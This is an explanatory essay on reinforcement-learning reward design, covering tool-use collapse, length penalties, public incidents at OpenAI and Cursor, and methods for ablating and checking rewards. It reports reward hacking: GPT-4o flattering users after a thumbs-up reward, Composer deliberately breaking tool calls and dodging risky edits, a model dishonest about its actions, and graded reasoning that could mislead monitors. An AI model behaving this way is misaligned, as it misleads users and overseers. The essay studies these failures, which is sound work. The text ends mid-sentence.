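How much a tool improves accuracy depends on how well the agent currently uses it. Suppose a skilled searcher would gain 30 points, but an untrained agent writes poor queries and gains only 3. The untrained agent then earns more reward by answering at once, so, like the agent that learned to jump into the pit, it gets no practice at the harder option.

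*CARE-PO* (2026) reports such a collapse in an agent with 27 billion parameters. Partway through training with a conventional efficiency reward, the agent moved towards making no tool calls. When every attempt in a group skips the tool, GRPO cannot compare them with an attempt that uses it. *CARE-PO* therefore adds a successful recorded attempt to each group and scores calls according to the evidence they provide. Agents trained this way avoided the collapse at every model size tested.

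A milder version appeared when Wan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to search for answers to difficult questions. They compared training without a length term, training with a length penalty that was stronger on easier questions, and their own method. When every attempt at a question succeeds, their method replaces the reward by training the model to imitate a recent average of itself.

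| Training | Accuracy | Average turns | Tokens, easy questions | Tokens, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length term | 29.5% | 5.41 | 3,532 | 4,065 |
| Length penalty | 22.6% | 4.66 | 2,708 | 3,426 |
| Imitation on solved questions | 30.7% | 5.24 | 2,706 | 4,252 |

The penalty and the imitation method shortened answers to easy questions by almost the same amount. But only the penalty also shortened answers to hard questions, which probably explains much of its loss of accuracy.

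*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) found a smaller loss in an agent that judges computer code. A length penalty applied throughout training cut the median number of turns from 10 to 7 and the success rate from 62.3 to 59.1 per cent. The paper's preferred penalty applies only to unusually long attempts that earn a reward of at least 0.9, and only when at least a quarter of the attempts in the group share the top reward. It therefore does not penalise failed attempts or rare successes. Training with this penalty avoided a late fall in reward seen without any length control.

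*FrogNano* (2026), which trains a coding agent, also penalises length only in successful attempts. Before taking length into account, it discards groups in which every attempt gets the same task reward, so a group of equally successful attempts can't push the agent to be brief for its own sake. *SearchArt* (2026) instead raises the reward as a search agent approaches a minimum number of turns, then holds it level over a range, so that stopping very early earns less.

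Discounting favours finishing early even without length or turn penalties, an effect *ProCredit* (2026) calls a "length tax". With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, ten extra turns cut the value of a correct final answer by about 40 per cent.

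## What have reward changes done in language models used by the public?

The training runs described so far were experiments, so researchers lost little more than time when one collapsed. Companies also change the rewards of models that people already use, and their mistakes can affect millions of users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own coding models, have both publicly explained how a reward problem led to unwanted behaviour.

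### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated it. The model first learned from example answers, then went through reinforcement learning with several reward signals that reflected, among other things, whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it.

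On 25 April, OpenAI released an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update also changed how memory was used and included fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

OpenAI did not remove a term, but adding one reduces the relative weight of the rest. Suppose the primary signal gives 0.8 to a candid answer and 0.6 to a flattering one, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. With these invented numbers, the total rewards are:

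| Answer | No thumbs signal | Thumbs weight 0.3 | Thumbs weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

The flattering answer comes out ahead once the weight passes 0.5, although the primary signal favours the candid one as strongly as before.

OpenAI tests many adjustments separately and then combines them, which can hide this kind of problem. In the example, a thumbs weight of 0.3 cuts the candid answer's lead from 0.20 to 0.08. A second change that favoured flattery by another 0.12 would look equally harmless in its own test, but the two together would put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the model's flattery when combined with the others.

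The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

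OpenAI's checks before launch did not include a test for sycophancy, and the tests it did run generally looked good. It also gave candidate versions to a small number of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and gave too much praise, but OpenAI released it anyway.

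The trial with users was a poor task metric because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up would tend to do well in them even if its answers had become worse.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

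OpenAI described the restored version's responses as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, a late March update called GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GG came before the April update, so the signal added in April cannot explain all of the sycophancy.

User feedback may already have encouraged flattery by another route. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how the company shapes its models. It attributes the problems with the April update to too much attention to short-term feedback.

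Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Their examples extend well beyond the few days when HH was in use, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the April reward change.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when trial users liked the model. It has since cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would go ahead without asking permission.

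### Broken tool calls and deferred edits

Cursor's mistake was to leave some outcomes out of the reward. In an earlier model, it had done this on purpose. The model, Tab, suggests code as a programmer types, and Cursor wanted it to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance was at least 25 per cent. An accepted suggestion therefore earned 0.75, a rejected one lost 0.25 and making no suggestion earned 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion has an average reward of:

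0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

When the chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent, the expected reward for a suggestion is negative, so the model earns more by making no suggestion. Cursor reports that the new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher. If the model had the same number of chances to make a suggestion, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to reject.

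Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out larger tasks by calling tools that read files or run commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains it on real use. The company collects users' reactions, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

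At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them. Suppose success earns 1 and failure loses 1:

| Choice | 80% chance of success | 30% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the task | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Broken call, example discarded | 0 | 0 |
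| Broken call, counted as a failure | −1 | −1 |

On the harder task, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward, while a discarded example counts as zero. The model therefore does better when its example is discarded, as the agent did by jumping into the pit.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls deliberately, but training can produce this behaviour without any intention to cheat. Training discards the examples with broken calls, so it does not directly make those calls more likely. But it does make failed attempts with valid calls less likely, and because the probabilities of all the model's options add up to 1, the broken calls gain some of the probability that the valid ones lose.

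The size of the incentive depends on the training algorithm. Many algorithms subtract an average reward before updating the model, so discarding an example has the same effect as giving it an average reward rather than zero. If the average covers many tasks, training encourages the model to break calls on any task where its expected reward is below that average. Comparing several attempts at the same task would largely remove this incentive, but users normally want only one response to a request.

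Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. But scoring every outcome is hard, and a less obvious version of the problem then appeared. Part of Composer's reward came from its code edits, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Asking a question changed no code, so the model could not lose reward for a bad edit.

Cursor could not treat every question as a failure, because asking is right when a request is ambiguous. According to Jackson and colleagues, the incentive never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. The company noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share. Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula. One possible remedy is a small penalty for each question. With the rewards in the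 table and a penalty of 0.4, asking would earn more reward than editing only when the chance of a successful edit was below 30 per cent, instead of 50.

The same team reports that real-time training improved Composer 1.5 in a comparison between groups of users. Its edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These figures don't isolate the effect of either fix. A model could also raise the share of its edits that users keep by avoiding risky ones, so Cursor had to watch the number of edits as well.

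Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed when real users judge the results, because people trying to get work done will notice it. That seems reasonable for a broken tool call, but less so for flattery, which GPT-4o's users rewarded through their ratings.

Cursor has continued to add reward terms as it finds new problems. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor also adds rewards to counter behaviour that appears during training, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal and neglecting other tools. It leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation so that small differences in style do not have too much influence when every attempt is equally correct.

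Penalising a bad tool call may do little in a long task. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that one error among hundreds of tool calls barely changes the final reward. For that model, Cursor added feedback at the point of the mistake. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the training system inserts a reminder of the available tools and calculates how the model would have acted with that reminder. It then trains the model to act that way without it.

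### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

OpenAI's account of a more harmless habit gives better evidence about how a rewarded behaviour spreads. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 came out. OpenAI measured this in November 2025, when it checked for verbal tics after complaints about an overfamiliar tone, but the increase did not seem especially alarming.

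A larger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted a second investigation. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for the Nerdy style. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers containing the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training task that didn't contain them. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to answers with these words. OpenAI doesn't give the average difference in score, so it is unclear how large the preference was.

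OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. As training made mentions of goblins more common with the prompt, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so an update that encourages a metaphor in one setting can encourage it in others.

The effects of narrow training can also spread in more serious ways. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) examines why models trained on wrong answers in one area, such as insecure code, can misbehave in many others.

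The habit spread less evenly among the personalities that the public used. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives these changes in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Decrease |

Mentions became about 40 times as common with the Nerdy personality but only 1.6 times as common with the default one. These figures come from released models, which differ in more than the Nerdy reward, so they do not contradict OpenAI's measurements during training. But they suggest that other instructions and training limited how far the habit spread.

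### Why the habit outlasted its reward

Mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. OpenAI attributes the drop to retiring the personality, so this was not a test of removing the reward. Total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds without any retraining if all Nerdy users had switched to the other personalities and those personalities had kept mentioning goblins at the same rate.

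OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The habit of mentioning goblins could persist without the reward because it had entered the training data. Reinforcement learning had made goblins more common in the models' answers, and OpenAI used some model-written answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. If 1 per cent of the examples mention a goblin, the model learns to mention one at roughly that rate, whatever the current reward function contains. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were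 appropriate.

Even with clean data, removing a reward does not necessarily make a model unlearn what the reward taught it. Suppose including a goblin used to add 0.1 to an answer's reward. After the designer deletes that term, equally good answers earn the same reward with or without goblins, so further training may hardly change how often goblins appear. A penalty for drifting from a reference model could help preserve the habit if the reference model already had it.

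For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI relied on an instruction not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that the instruction appeared twice in the system prompt, which became public before OpenAI explained it. PC Gamer objects that such an instruction leaves the root cause in place, which is true of GPT-5.5 itself. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction and allow the goblins again. Removing the reward and filtering the training data could prevent the problem in later models, but OpenAI's account does not report how often a model trained with both changes mentions goblins.

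### How far the companies' explanations can be trusted

Companies can observe effects in public products that a small experiment could miss. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, enough for a company to measure changes in how often a rare word appears in answers. Real users also respond in ways that a simulated environment may not reproduce, such as approving of flattery or giving up on a model that asks too many questions.

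The cause of the behaviour is harder to establish. OpenAI has not published a repeat of the April training with only the thumbs signal removed, which would isolate that signal's effect. Nor has it published a run with only that signal added, which would show whether it could cause the problem by itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff reached much the same diagnosis, concluding that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their reporting is good evidence of what OpenAI believed, but it does not independently test the cause.

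The goblin audit comes closer to isolating a cause because it compared scores for answers to the same task. But answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and may have earned higher rewards for that playfulness rather than for the word. Replacing the creature with an ordinary noun and rescoring the answer would help show whether the word itself affected the score. Cursor's explanation closely matches the incentives, but the company has not published a comparison run that kept the old reward.

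Companies also choose which facts to include. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode did not mention that the restored version was sycophantic too, and readers learned the details from journalists months later. Companies are more likely to have to explain problems publicly when users can see them, so published accounts probably overrepresent reward changes with obvious effects.

OpenAI later disclosed that, in some training runs, the models that helped set the reward had mistakenly been given the trained model's private reasoning along with its answers. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grading models, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI found no clear sign of such damage in the affected models, which included GPT-5.4 Thinking, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review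 of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis, and notes that Anthropic had accidentally done the same thing in its own training.

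## How do people revise a reward, and how far can their ablations be trusted?

Cursor's engineers trained Composer, saw it avoiding risky edits and changed its reward. Like them, most designers write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, change a term and train again. After several rounds, the reward suits the agent they have been training, which makes it harder to tell from an ablation what any one term does.

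### Trial and error in practice

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined 10 of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had tuned the weights or revised the terms until the car drove satisfactorily. At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping. One penalised changing lanes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

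Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward within the past year, and 22 had refined it by trial and error. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving, and seven because it had found a loophole. Most judged their rewards by watching the trained agent (18) or plotting a separate performance measure (15). Six plotted the return from the reward they were revising, so their measure changed whenever the reward did.

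Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward in a one-hour session. All had training or research experience in reinforcement learning, and just over half were PhD students. The task, called Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

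A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the task metric, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants added shaping. They tried about four rewards each, and 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water.

One participant chose −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty only, 0.3 for hungry only and 1 for neither. Like 83 per cent of participants, this person had ranked the states from worst to best. But the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent adds up its rewards and can collect up to 60 over an episode without ever eating.

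Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning shaping terms that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and for correcting the true reward when an agent's behaviour shows that the reward measures some outcome badly. They object to designers doing both with a single formula, because a change that helps the agent learn may also change its goal.

### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

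A designer can also overfit a reward by choosing one that works well with a particular algorithm but worse than an alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings. To see how common this might be, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by the task metric. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (the size of each update) and ranked the rewards again. They also used Q-learning, PPO and two other neural-network algorithms, A2C and DDQN, to test 107 rewards written by participants.

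They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

| What changed | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
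| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Any other pair of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two rankings order only 53.5 per cent of reward pairs the same way, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. For example, one reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further training runs, agents trained on it went without hunger for an average of about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 with a discount factor of 0.99.

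The correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat, because an average over ten runs is noisy, and noise alone lowers the correlation between two rankings. Comparing two batches of runs with identical settings would show by how much. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, so some of the differences between the rankings may have nothing to do with learning. The evidence also comes from one small grid, though its reward has only four numbers, so there is less to overfit than in a robot's reward with 14 terms.

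The participants' own choices showed a similar pattern. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that performed better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. With DDQN, one person's rejected reward led to about 28 steps without hunger per episode, compared with 0.2 for the reward they submitted.

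The figure of 15 out of 22 depends on a broad definition of overfitting. It was enough for a rejected reward to outperform the chosen one by four steps per episode with any one of the three algorithms, and Booth and colleagues did not use the participants' own algorithm settings in this test. Some participants may simply have chosen a poor reward rather than overfitted one.

### How tuning distorts an ablation

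Booth and colleagues warn that overfitting a reward to a learning algorithm can make ablations of that algorithm misleading. If a researcher tunes a reward for the full algorithm, then removes a component and keeps the same reward, performance may fall because the reward no longer suits the reduced algorithm, even if the component was of little use.

The same reasoning applies to removing a reward term, because the designer chose the other weights with that term in place. Suppose a robot moving at v metres per second receives this reward at each step:

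r = 2v − bv² − cv²

In this example, a robot's best speed is 1/(b + c) metres per second, where b is the weight of an energy penalty and c is the weight of a wear penalty. The designer wants the robot to move at 1 metre per second, and finds by trial and error that b = 0.5 and c = 0.5 work. Setting b = 1 and c = 0 would also work, so the wear penalty isn't needed to reach that speed. But deleting it while leaving b at 0.5 doubles the best speed to 2 metres per second, which makes the penalty look essential.

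The remaining weights can therefore be left alone to test what the term does in this particular reward, or retuned to test whether a designer could manage without it. If they are retuned, the full and reduced rewards need the same tuning budget, or the comparison will favour whichever had more attempts, as may have happened with RIDE's count-only version.

Readers often can't check how much a reward has been tuned. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten driving papers, and only one fully described its reward, discount factor, termination rules and time step.

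### A separate value estimate for each term

Researchers can also study a term by looking at how it affects the agent's decisions during training. MacGlashan and colleagues give the value network a separate output for each term, so the walking robot's network would have one output predicting future progress reward, another predicting future effort penalty, and so on. The algorithm bootstraps each estimate separately, then uses their weighted sum to improve the policy as usual.

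Their exact definition of influence compares the best policies with and without a term, which would be expensive to find. In practice, they ask how much removing the term from the sum would change the next small adjustment to the action. Because the total is a sum, this simplifies to:

influence of term i = λ × ‖∇ₐ(wᵢQᵢ)‖

Qᵢ is the value estimate for the term, wᵢ is its weight and λ is a step size. The gradient ∇ₐ measures how steeply the estimate changes with the action. Suppose driving a motor harder raises the progress estimate by 3 per unit, lowers the effort estimate by 1 and leaves a survival estimate of 100 unchanged. Progress then has 75 per cent of the influence, effort 25 per cent and survival none.

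MacGlashan and colleagues used this to find out why a simulated two-legged walker tended to stand still early in training on an obstacle course. The reward included forward progress and a penalty for falling. At first, the falling penalty had far more influence than the progress reward, and the agent's estimates of future progress reward were close to zero. A random policy falls much more often than it walks, so the agent's early experience included many penalties and almost no progress reward.

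This suggested that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so MacGlashan and colleagues raised its weight gradually during training. Over ten runs, the walker made more forward progress early on, and the progress reward had the greater influence from near the start. The change mainly sped up learning, since the agent eventually found a good policy even without it.

A reward term's influence depends on the agent's current policy, but removing the term and retraining can produce a different policy that visits states the current agent never reaches. For example, the falling penalty may have little influence once a walker rarely falls, but a walker retrained without it might learn a faster gait that falls often. Low influence late in training is a reason to test removing a term, but isn't enough to justify deleting it.

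A term can also look useless because the agent lacks the information to predict it. In a simulated moon landing, the reward for landing arrived many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations didn't change in between. Adding a timer to the observations cut the error in predicting this reward from 5.61 to 1.05. Without a separate estimate for each reward term, a designer might have blamed the landing reward's weight.

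The method is slower than ordinary training. On the walking task, the version that matched or exceeded the original algorithm's performance made 26 updates per second, while the original made 174.

### Terms that overlap or depend on each other

Removing terms one at a time can miss the effect of a pair. Suppose a robot can walk, for a return of 10, or bounce, which is faster but incurs a torque penalty of 4 and a penalty of 4 for jerky commands. Walking incurs neither. The table gives the return from bouncing in two cases, with the better gait in brackets:

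| Penalties kept | Bouncing earns 12 before penalties | Bouncing earns 16 before penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 (walk) | 8 (walk) |
| Torque only | 8 (walk) | 12 (bounce) |
| Jerky commands only | 8 (walk) | 12 (bounce) |
| Neither | 12 (bounce) | 16 (bounce) |

When bouncing earns 12, either penalty alone is enough to prevent it. Removing just one has no effect, so a designer might conclude that both are useless and delete them, which would make the robot bounce. When bouncing earns 16, both penalties are needed to prevent it, so each looks essential.

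A leave-one-out design starts from the full reward and removes each term in turn. An add-one-in design starts from a minimal reward, such as speed alone, and adds each term in turn. In the example, the two designs lead to opposite conclusions about each penalty. If bouncing earns 12, each penalty looks useless when removed but sufficient when added. If bouncing earns 16, removing each penalty makes it look essential, while adding it makes it look useless.

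A factorial design tests every combination of terms, so it shows both patterns, but the number of rewards to test doubles with each added term. For the 14 terms in *CARO*'s walking reward, leave-one-out needs 15 rewards and a full factorial needs 16,384. Testing every single removal and every pair needs 106, which is still a lot when each reward requires several training runs.

Removing terms in groups that serve the same purpose, such as all the penalties on jerky movement, takes fewer training runs. If removing a group has no effect, the designer can probably do without all of it. If it does, a factorial design can test every combination of the group's terms, which takes only eight rewards for a group of three. Without this follow-up, it is unclear which terms caused the effect, as when four terms were removed at once from the reward of Verma's search agent.

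*DPEPO* tested all four combinations of two exploration rewards in language-model agents, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

### How many training runs are enough?

Each training run depends on random numbers set by a seed. Suppose success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With five runs for each of two rewards, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/5), or about 9.5 points. A drop of 10 points after removing a term could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 18 runs per reward.

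Testing many terms also produces false alarms. In 14 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51 per cent.

Choosing the best of many rewards makes chance differences look larger. In the experiments by Booth and colleagues, one reward averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over a whole training run with DDQN and 107 with A2C. They chose it because of this large gap. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap remained but had nearly halved.

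Over 1,000 new runs, the reward that had ranked first out of 5,196 at a discount factor of 0.8 no longer came first. It averaged about 88,000, compared with about 107,000 for the reward that had ranked first at 0.99. The original ranking used only ten runs per reward, so luck probably contributed to the winner's score.

Ablations can have the same bias because designers usually try many versions of the full reward but only one of each reduced reward. If 20 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best will score about 9 points above average. Rerunning the chosen reward and its ablations with new seeds removes this advantage.

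### Checking a reward before training

Some mistakes in a reward can be found without training an agent. Knox and colleagues suggest calculating the returns of a few imagined episodes and checking whether people would rank the episodes in the same order. They compared a car that crashes halfway through its journey with one that stays parked. Of the nine driving rewards for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash a higher return.

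Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks a set of episodes, and the reward ranks them by return. Without ties, the score is:

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

In their example, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas most people would prefer the reverse. The reward agrees with people on the other five pairs, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The score does not reflect how serious the disagreement is. This reward would favour driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ended in a crash.

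Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw scores based on an "expert" ranking. But that ranking came from the task metric itself, so it was more reliable than a real person's might be.

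*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which 11 practitioners tuned all eight weights of a moon-landing reward. Six of them saw the score and five did not. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts if the designer had seen the score, and in 20 per cent if not. The groups were small, and the standard error in the group without the score was also 20 points, which implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Even participants who saw the score adjusted the weights about 44 times on average.

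An agent may fail to learn the desired behaviour from a reward that scores highly. Suppose a person ranks the walking robot's four policies as walk, run, stand still and stumble, with stumbling last because it might break the robot. The full reward puts stumbling slightly ahead of standing still, so it scores 0.67. Deleting the progress reward reverses that pair and raises the score to a perfect 1, but an untrained robot learns to stand still under this reward and never discovers walking.

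Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use the agent's own early behaviour to predict what training will encourage. They studied rewards from models that judge a robot's success from camera images. Their check has four steps:

1. Run the untuned policy.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a failure involving the wrong object or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward.
4. Expect wrong-object failures to increase if they score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

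In one task, a robot had to open the middle of three drawers. Opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, almost as much as a success (0.64) and well above the average for all attempts (0.32). After training, the success rate rose by about 10 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose by about 11 points, which a designer who looked only at the success rate would have missed.

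The prediction was right in all nine studies, and in seven it came before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It should also work for hand-written rewards, since a designer can re-score recorded episodes with one term set to zero.

However, the check can only find behaviour that the policy already shows. For the untrained walking robot, deleting the crash penalty makes stumbling much better than standing still, so the check would predict more stumbling. It would not predict that the robot will eventually run, because an untrained robot never runs.

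People can also set weights by comparing imagined outcomes. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) generate pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two respects, such as fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown or more under a looser one. They choose weights that fit the stated preferences. In tests on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway driving, these rewards matched the true one better than rewards a language model wrote directly. The preferences came from a known reward or a language model, so the tests don't show how well people would make these comparisons.

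### A procedure for revising a reward

These findings suggest the following procedure for deciding whether to delete a term:

1. **Fix the task metric first.** Record side effects such as falls and energy use separately, and decide in advance how large a loss would matter.

2. **Log every term separately, along with episode length and the reason each episode ended.** Very short episodes that end in falls suggest early quitting. Episodes that all reach the time limit while the progress reward stays near zero suggest that the robot is standing still.

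3. **Watch episodes from several seeds and stages of training.** Include the worst ones.

4. **Write down the exploit that each deletion might allow.** Without the crash penalty, the robot might dive forward. Without the effort penalty, it might tap its feet rapidly, and without the progress reward, it might never start moving. Re-score recorded episodes under the reduced reward to see which of these behaviours would gain.

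5. **Change one thing at a time.** If two terms discourage the same behaviour, also test removing both.

6. **Retrain from the beginning with new seeds.** Run the full reward again with the same number of seeds, and report every run, since an average can hide a few that collapsed. If the aim is to find out whether the term is necessary, retune the remaining weights and give both rewards the same tuning budget.

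7. **Repeat the comparison with a second algorithm.** In their grid-world study, Muslimani and colleagues judged each reward with three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten seeds, a total of 540 training runs. That is too many for most robots, but even a few runs with one other algorithm can show whether an effect depends on the algorithm used to tune the reward.

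## Can software revise the reward by itself?

Revising a reward carefully takes many training runs, and somebody has to read the logs from each. Since 2023, researchers have given much of this work to language models, which can write a reward function as code, read a summary of the training results and revise the function. The rewards they find often beat hand-written ones on the chosen task metric, but the behaviour can still be wrong if the metric leaves something out.

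### Eureka's loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the loop that many later systems build on. They gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, a description of the task and the simulator's source code without its reward function. The loop then had four steps:

1. The model writes 16 reward functions, each with its terms listed separately.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
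3. The system scores the policies on a fixed task metric and keeps the best reward.
4. The model receives that reward's code, along with the value of every term, the task metric and the episode length at about ten points during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

Eureka uses a language model as the designer in the reward design problem. For each task, it ran five searches of five rounds each and could try up to 400 rewards in total.

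Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. People had tuned the learning algorithm's settings together with the experts' rewards, which favoured those rewards, but Eureka had the advantage of picking the best of its many attempts.

The training curves of the separate terms were an important part of the feedback, because a single score can show that a reward failed but not which term caused the failure. When Ma and colleagues fed back only the task metric, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent, with larger losses on tasks that had more state variables.

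### Following one term through the search

Eureka's prompt tells the model to consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding any term whose value hardly changes during training. In one example, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. Its reward included a term called "track_reward" that stayed at zero throughout. The model deleted it and added a posture term, eʰ, where h is the height of the torso. The new reward also had a speed term, eᵛ, where v is the forward speed. Training on it gave these values:

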